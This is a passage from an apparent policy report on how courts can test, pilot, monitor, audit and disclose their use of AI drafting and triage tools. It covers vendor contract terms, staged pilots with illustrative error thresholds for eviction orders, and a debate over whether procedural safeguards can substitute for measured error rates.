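The National Center for State Courts recommends versions of most of these terms in its guide on AI readiness. It also recommends that courts reserve the right to refuse an update that nobody has properly evaluated, and insist on a fixed trial period before committing. Its contract advice doesn't mention a right to publish test results, which a court should add. The audit right it recommends mainly covers whether the vendor handles data as promised, so the court should extend it to errors in the output.

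Notice of changes is hard to secure when a tool relies on several suppliers. Learned Hand combines models from three companies, and a change to any of those models could alter its drafts. The contract should require the vendor to pass on its suppliers' notices and to keep using the tested model version for as long as the supplier offers it. These terms may not be enough, because Williams cites research showing that a model's performance can shift while its version name stays the same. A court can check for such shifts by running the same 20 or 30 test files every month, whether or not the vendor has announced a change.

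Exit terms matter because courts sometimes choose the wrong product. Nevada's courts bought software to build a portal for monitoring guardians, who manage the affairs of people unable to do so themselves. Testing showed that the software wasn't flexible enough, so the courts moved the project to a product they already owned. They lost the purchase price and some staff time but found the problem before launch.

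### Which checklist items produce evidence

The NCSC guide includes a 15-item checklist for courts that license AI tools. Many of the items are sensible but would not help a court learn how often the tool makes mistakes.

| What the court gets | Checklist items |
|---|---|
| Evidence about errors | Bias and accuracy controls; validation and measurable outcomes; model drift and change management, which includes the right to test updates |
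| Evidence about other things | Security and privacy; transparency; reliability of the service; costs; termination, audit and exit |
| Promises, references or the court's own paperwork | Judicial authority; risk and benefit assessment; data ownership; integration; vendor expertise; support and training; performance guarantees |

The performance guarantees cover how often the service is available and how fast it responds, so a tool could meet all of them while citing a made-up case in every draft. A court can add a remedy to the contract, such as a refund and the right to end the contract immediately if the share of drafts with grave errors exceeds the limit set in the court's own test.

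A vendor could also satisfy the items in the first row with a "validation report" based on files it selected itself. Such a report has the same weaknesses as a benchmark score. The court should ask for the test files, the reference labels and a record of every failure, or treat the report only as the vendor's assurance.

### A pilot in four stages

A pilot should expose as few people as possible to a tool whose error rate is unknown. The Texas courts did this with their filing software. They started with a single case type, in a pilot small enough that they could tolerate a total failure, and moved to busier case types as they grew more confident.

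New York ran a broader pilot but had less to measure. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes a two-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees. It reports that the vast majority of the feedback was positive. Feedback can show whether users like a tool and find it convenient, but it can't include errors they haven't noticed.

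Suppose the housing court wants a tool to draft orders on late applications to set aside an eviction. Eight judges decide 1,200 of these applications a year. The court might set the following rules, which use the severity grades from its statement of use. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an established standard.

| Stage | Cases | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 124 closed cases | The statement of use is approved and the contract allows testing | Three or more drafts have a grave error |
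| Silent running | 200 new cases, over about nine weeks | The tool has passed on past cases | Five or more drafts have a grave error, or the tool fails to produce a draft for more than ten files |
| Limited live use | 100 cases before two judges, over about four months | The tool has passed silent running, and the judges have passed a planted-error test | A grave error remains after the judge's review, or the work takes as long as before |
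| Extension | One new group of judges at a time | The court has published the earlier results | Monitoring finds more errors than the court allows |

The limit of three grave errors in 124 cases comes from the same arithmetic as the earlier tables. A tool that makes a grave error in 5% of its drafts would have just under a 5% chance of passing, and one with a 1% rate would pass about 87% of the time. A rate approaching 5% would be far too high for signed orders, but these drafts still go to a judge. If the court doubts that its judges would catch the errors, it should set a stricter limit and test more files.

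In **silent running**, the tool drafts orders in live cases, but nobody involved in deciding them sees the drafts. Lawyers later score the tool's drafts and the clerks' first drafts against the same answer key. This stage can reveal problems that don't show up in a tidy set of closed cases, such as a new form that the scanner can't read or a service that fails on busy mornings.

It can also reveal mistakes by the court. A scorer might discover that a judge has overlooked a tenant's only defence, while there is still time to correct the order. Keeping quiet to protect the experiment would be indefensible. Before the stage begins, the court should name a senior judge to whom scorers must report any such mistake within a day, and decide how to tell the parties. Scorers also have to work quickly enough to find mistakes before an eviction takes place.

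In **limited live use**, two judges work with the drafts. Before each order goes out, a second lawyer reads the file from the start, so an error the judge misses shouldn't reach the tenant. If none of the 100 orders has a grave error after the judge's review, the court can rule out a grave-error rate of 3% or more at that stage.

When an error occurs at this stage, the court should pause and investigate before deciding whether to abandon the tool. Even if only one order in 200 contains a grave error after review, a set of 100 orders has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If a clerk uploaded the wrong file, the court can fix the procedure and resume. If the tool ignores attachments, the court should test the next version on past cases again.

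A court should also return to the first stage when it extends the tool to a new type of case, such as repair disputes with photographs and inspectors' reports. Adding judges for the same type of case is a smaller step, but the new judges still need to take the reviewer test.

### Monitoring after adoption

Once the second lawyer stops reading every file, the court needs another way to find errors that nobody reports. It should keep checking a random sample of unflagged files for a triage tool, and a similar sample of drafts that judges signed without editing for a drafting tool.

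Williams points out that a high rate of acceptance on first review can mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. The two look the same in a usage report, but a lawyer can tell them apart by reading the files behind ten unedited orders each month. The lawyer should also read about five edited orders, because a judge may fix a draft's wording without noticing that it omits a defence.

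With a sample of this size, a court may take months to notice that a tool has got worse. If an update raised the share of signed orders with a grave error from 1% to 5%, a court checking 15 orders a month would have a 54% chance of finding at least one such error in the first month and a 90% chance within three months. In those three months it would have signed about 300 orders, about 15 of them with a grave error. The court should therefore test each new version before anyone uses it, rather than rely on routine sampling.

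#### Reversals, corrections and user ratings

Appeal results are easy to collect but are weak evidence of the tool's quality. Most parties don't appeal, those who do may wait months for a decision, and a tenant without a lawyer may never learn that the order ignored a defence. If 24 of the 1,200 orders go to appeal, no appeal court reviews the other 1,176. A reversal can also concern a question on which reasonable judges disagree. The court should read each reversed order to see whether the tool contributed, but it shouldn't take a low reversal rate as proof of quality.

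Correction counts are ambiguous too. If judges correct twice as many drafts in March as in February, the tool may have got worse, or the judges may have started reading more carefully after a training session. The sample of signed orders can help the court decide which is more likely.

Orange County's court in California lets employees rate each answer from EVA, a chatbot that explains court procedures to staff, as correct, partially correct or wrong. Experts use the ratings to update the source documents. This is an easy way to find obvious mistakes. But about half of the entry-level staff are new or have held their role for less than two years. The court built EVA because these employees don't yet know the procedures, which also makes it hard for them to recognise a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

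Nevada's account of its guardianship portal relies even more on users' opinions. The portal is meant to detect signs of financial fraud that human reviewers may miss. According to the NCSC case study, feedback from user groups showed that the portal was performing well and meeting its goals. Users can judge whether reporting has become easier, but not how much fraud the software missed. The court could test that by running the software on old guardianship accounts in which investigators had already found fraud.

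#### When to test again

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts recommends continuing evaluation, with more frequent and deeper checks for riskier tools. It also recommends changing the test questions regularly so that vendors can't prepare their products for them. But a court needs some files to stay the same so that it can compare versions of a tool. It could keep two thirds of its retest set secret and unchanged, and replace the rest each time.

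Courts should retest a tool when the law changes, as well as after a software update. Williams notes that an unchanged tool can become wrong when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. Suppose the deadline for setting aside an eviction order rises from 14 to 21 days on 1 July. A tool that keeps using the old deadline will treat applications made between day 15 and day 21 as late. The court should test the tool on files from before and after 1 July, because applying the new deadline to every case would also be wrong.

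The mix of cases can change as well. If a legal aid clinic opens nearby, the court may start to receive longer applications with more exhibits. Staff can spot such changes by tracking simple figures, such as average file length and the share of files that arrive as scans. If the share of scans doubles, the old overall error rate no longer applies, even if the error rates for scanned and typed files haven't changed.

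Staff may also find new uses for the tool. A subcommittee of New York's AI advisory committee uses the term "function creep" for cases where staff gradually start using a tool approved for a narrow administrative task for substantive decisions that nobody has validated. An evaluator could read 30 logged requests each quarter and compare them with the statement of use. If a clerk has asked the scheduling tool which tenant has the stronger case, the evaluator would have good reason to speak to the clerk and check whether other staff are doing the same.

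#### Incident reports

The Consortium suggests building in a way for users to flag problems. When a user flags one, the tool should automatically save the file, the instruction, the draft and the software version, since a busy clerk is unlikely to collect them. The clerk then only has to describe the error and say whether it reached a party. The log should also include errors that someone caught in time, because the next reviewer may miss the same one.

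A court that receives no incident reports may have a good tool, or its staff may not report errors because they fear blame. The court should compare the reports with the errors found in its random samples. If the samples suggest about 12 grave errors a year and staff reported one, most errors are going unnoticed or unreported.

If an error reached a party, the court should also tell that party what happened and how to seek a correction. A log that only the court can read would help the court improve the software but leave a wrongly evicted tenant without a remedy.

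### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor can check whether a court has tested its tool honestly and whether its monitoring works. The auditor needs more than the final orders:

- the software versions and the dates on which the court used them
- the standing instructions and the instructions for each case
- logs of the retrieved passages and original drafts
- the reference labels, including disagreements between annotators
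- the reviewers' edits and the time they spent
- the incident log and the list of cases excluded from testing

Judges' edits to the tool's drafts are especially important to an auditor, because signed orders alone don't show how many errors the judges had to catch. Suppose 1% of a court's signed orders contain a grave error. The tool might make such errors in 2% of its drafts, with judges catching half, or in 20%, with judges catching 95%. In the second case, judges could sign many bad orders if they were tired or careless for a few weeks.

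Williams warns that testing a commercial tool only through its output gives a lower bound on its failure rate, because auditors can see some failures only by examining the model itself. This seems too strong if the aim is just to estimate the error rate on cases like those sampled, which lawyers can do by checking a random sample of drafts against the full files. Without access to the model, though, they will find it harder to explain the errors or predict how the tool will behave on unfamiliar cases.

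#### Judicial independence and secrecy

Judges have good reasons to worry about such an audit. The edits could show that a judge first meant to rule for the landlord and then changed their mind. A government ministry with those records could use them to pressure judges whose decisions it dislikes. Judges who expect strangers to read their rough thoughts may also stop recording them, or use a private chatbot that leaves no court record.

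According to Williams, New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records subject to audit and disclosure. A New York trial court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as material prepared for trial. Judges' prompts could reveal at least as much about their thinking as a litigant's do, so courts need clear rules about who may see judges' prompts and when.

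An audit can gather the evidence it needs and still protect judicial independence. The judiciary should appoint the auditor and replace judges' names with codes that only the court can decipher. The auditor should wait until the time for appeal has passed, then check the drafts for errors of fact and law without judging whether the outcome was wise. The public report should give figures for the tool and for the judges as a group. A small court may have to pool its figures with those of other courts, because if only one judge hears housing cases, readers will know whose figures they are.

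A draft produced before the judge gave any view reveals little about the judge's thinking, unlike an instruction such as "explain why the tenant's account isn't credible." The court could therefore give the auditor all the original drafts but only a random sample of instructions and edits.

The auditor can read sealed files on the court's own computers, under the same duty of secrecy as staff, and take away only counts of errors. This is easier if the court controls the system, as in Texas, where the courts own the servers and the data. If the law forbids this access, court staff can score the sealed cases, and the auditor should report that nobody outside the court checked them. Leaving sealed cases out of the audit without saying so could hide poor results in family and juvenile cases, where records are often sealed.

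#### Existing evaluations

None of the published evaluations discussed so far is an independent audit. The developers of the Default Assistant in Los Angeles tested their own tool, and so did the Superior Court of Québec. The claim that the Texas software outperforms people comes from an interview with the courts' director of information services. These people know their tools well, and the Los Angeles team published unflattering results about its own. But an auditor with no stake in the tool might have chosen different files or counted doubtful answers differently.

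### Telling the parties

Courts have spent much more effort deciding whether lawyers must disclose their use of AI than whether judges must. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that judges and courts have often decided individually whether to adopt AI and don't always disclose when they use it.

California's rules distinguish between administrative work and deciding cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), a court's policy must require disclosure when the final version of material it gives the public "consists entirely of" AI output. The disclosure must identify the system and describe how the court used it. This rule covers all work by court staff, but it covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. For rulings, under a separate standard, judges "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public.

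The word "entirely" leaves a large gap in the rule. If a clerk changes one date in a notice that software wrote, the court could argue that the notice no longer needs a label. The judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit a draft before adopting it, so their rulings would rarely need a label even if the rule applied to them. CalMatters found the same threshold in the policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside courts.

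New York's advisory committee attached ethical guidance for judges to its annual report. The guidance lets judges use approved tools to help with drafting and makes them solely responsible for the result, but it doesn't state a duty to tell the parties about that use. It does quote an existing rule about human advisers, which requires a judge who gets advice from a disinterested expert on the law to tell the parties who the expert is, give them a copy of any written advice and allow them a reasonable chance to respond.

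#### Arguments for and against disclosure

The rule on experts suggests a strong argument for disclosure. If a tool supplies a legal theory that neither side raised, the losing party should have a chance to answer it, as it would if a professor had suggested the theory. But judges also discuss cases with their law clerks and read textbooks without notifying anyone. An AI tool resembles a textbook when it finds a statute and an outside adviser when it recommends a result. The New York guidance doesn't define the boundary between these uses.

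Disclosure can also help catch errors. Opposing lawyers found the mistakes in the two federal orders that AI tools helped produce in 2025. Parties who know that software drafted an order have a reason to check whether it left out one of their arguments. The Consortium says relevant information about a legal AI tool should be available to people who receive its output as well as those who use it.

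Judges who oppose disclosure can reply that they answer for every word they sign, whoever drafted it. A notice might encourage losing parties to appeal over the software instead of the judge's reasoning, or make them distrust a sound ruling. It could also become meaningless as AI spreads through ordinary search and word-processing programs. The New York State Unified Court System report makes a related argument about lawyers' filings. The committee sees no reason to require disclosure of AI use at the time of filing if the filer has carefully reviewed the document.

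That argument is weaker for judges. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent and a judge, who can both challenge it, while an order takes effect unless somebody appeals. The argument also depends on careful review removing the errors. A court can't promise the parties that review makes disclosure unnecessary until it has measured how many errors its judges catch.

A reasonable compromise would be for the court to publish a list of its tools, their permitted tasks and their test results, and to notify the parties when a tool drafted the reasons for a ruling or suggested a legal ground that they hadn't argued. The published list would reveal nothing about any judge's deliberations. The notice could be as short as "The judge used a drafting tool to prepare this order and checked it against the file." Spelling checks and ordinary searches wouldn't need a notice. In a pilot on live cases, the parties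 should hear about the tool before the ruling, while they can still object.

### Whether procedure can replace evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that the state's legal institutions make a category error by prescribing a process when they can't find evidence about AI tools. Williams identifies six of these substitutes for evidence: written policies, private pilots, human review, specialists, local measurement and training.

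Some of these safeguards fail because they depend on measurements that nobody has made. Lawyers may consult a specialist about a tool's limits, but the specialist has no established error rates to consult either. Training courses tell people to learn what a tool can't do, when nobody has measured it. Under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, lawyers may check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it, but few lawyers have the means to run such a test.

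Williams objects that private pilots leave no lasting record and that local measurements are small and done differently each time. These objections also apply to much of what a single court can do. Courts can reduce these problems by using the same definitions and publishing the results, which is another reason to insist on the right to publish. If one court finds no grave errors in 30 drafts, it can rule out only a rate of about 10% or more. If ten courts each test 30 different drafts and find none, together they can rule out a rate of 1% or more, provided they use the same version of the tool on similar cases.

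#### The infrastructure Williams wants

Williams derives 15 requirements for a shared evaluation system from New York's documents and from measurement practice. The first nine describe what the system has to do:

| Requirement | What it would give a court |
|---|---|
| Failure rates by task | How often a tool misstates a holding, counted separately from other errors |
| Operational measures | Time saved, rework and the share of drafts accepted unchanged |
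| Comparison with present practice | The tool's results beside those of clerks |
| Defined and measured types of AI error | For example, how readily a tool accepts a false premise |
| Thresholds for each task | A stricter limit for a signed order than for an early memo |
| Shared benchmarks | The same public questions and answers for every product |
| Portable test software | A way to repeat the test on confidential files |
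| Methods for building reference answers | A procedure for questions on which lawyers disagree |
| Descriptions attached to results | The task, type of document, jurisdiction and version behind each figure |

The other six apply to the whole system, which should report results by task, stay current, record where tools and data come from, protect confidential files, handle long or badly scanned documents, and cover different languages and jurisdictions. New York's documents call for the first seven requirements in the table, so the courts and bar associations seem to know what they lack.

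Williams points to electronic discovery, in which software searches a large collection for the documents one side must hand over in a lawsuit, as proof that such evidence is possible. Computer scientists developed the measurements with lawyers' help, and courts have accepted the method for over a decade. Electronic discovery was easier to measure than drafting because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

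Many triage tools share those advantages. A registry has a fixed set of filings, and trained staff can decide whether each one has a signature. Courts could therefore hold these tools to a standard close to that of electronic discovery without waiting for researchers to learn how to score legal reasoning, which is harder.

#### The case for procedural safeguards

The best argument for procedural rules is that some checks work whatever the error rate is. A clerk who looks up every citation in a reliable database will find an invented case whether the tool invents one in ten or one in 10,000. A published error rate may be out of date after the tool's next update, but the duty to check still applies. New York's committee also says its model rule for filers makes people aware that AI tools invent things, which is useful even without a precise figure.

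Procedure also settles who is responsible. A tenant who loses her home because a tool invented an admission is not helped by the tool being right 99% of the time. She needs a way to challenge the order and a judge who had a duty to read the file. Courts have never required a measured error rate before letting a law clerk draft, and have relied on training, supervision and appeals. Requiring error rates only for software could keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would assist.

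This defence is convincing for errors that a complete and affordable check can find, but much weaker for errors of omission. The comparison with clerks also has limits. A judge can question a clerk about omissions and learn over months where that clerk is weak, while a software update can change a tool's behaviour overnight across a whole court system.

Williams shows that New York's institutions lack evidence about the tools, but doesn't measure whether their procedures reduce errors. A court can measure this by testing a procedure as it tests software. For example, it could give a draft with a defence deliberately left out to each of 20 reviewers who have taken the required AI course and 20 who will take it next month. If six of the trained reviewers and five of the others notice the omission, the court has little reason to count the course as protection against omissions.
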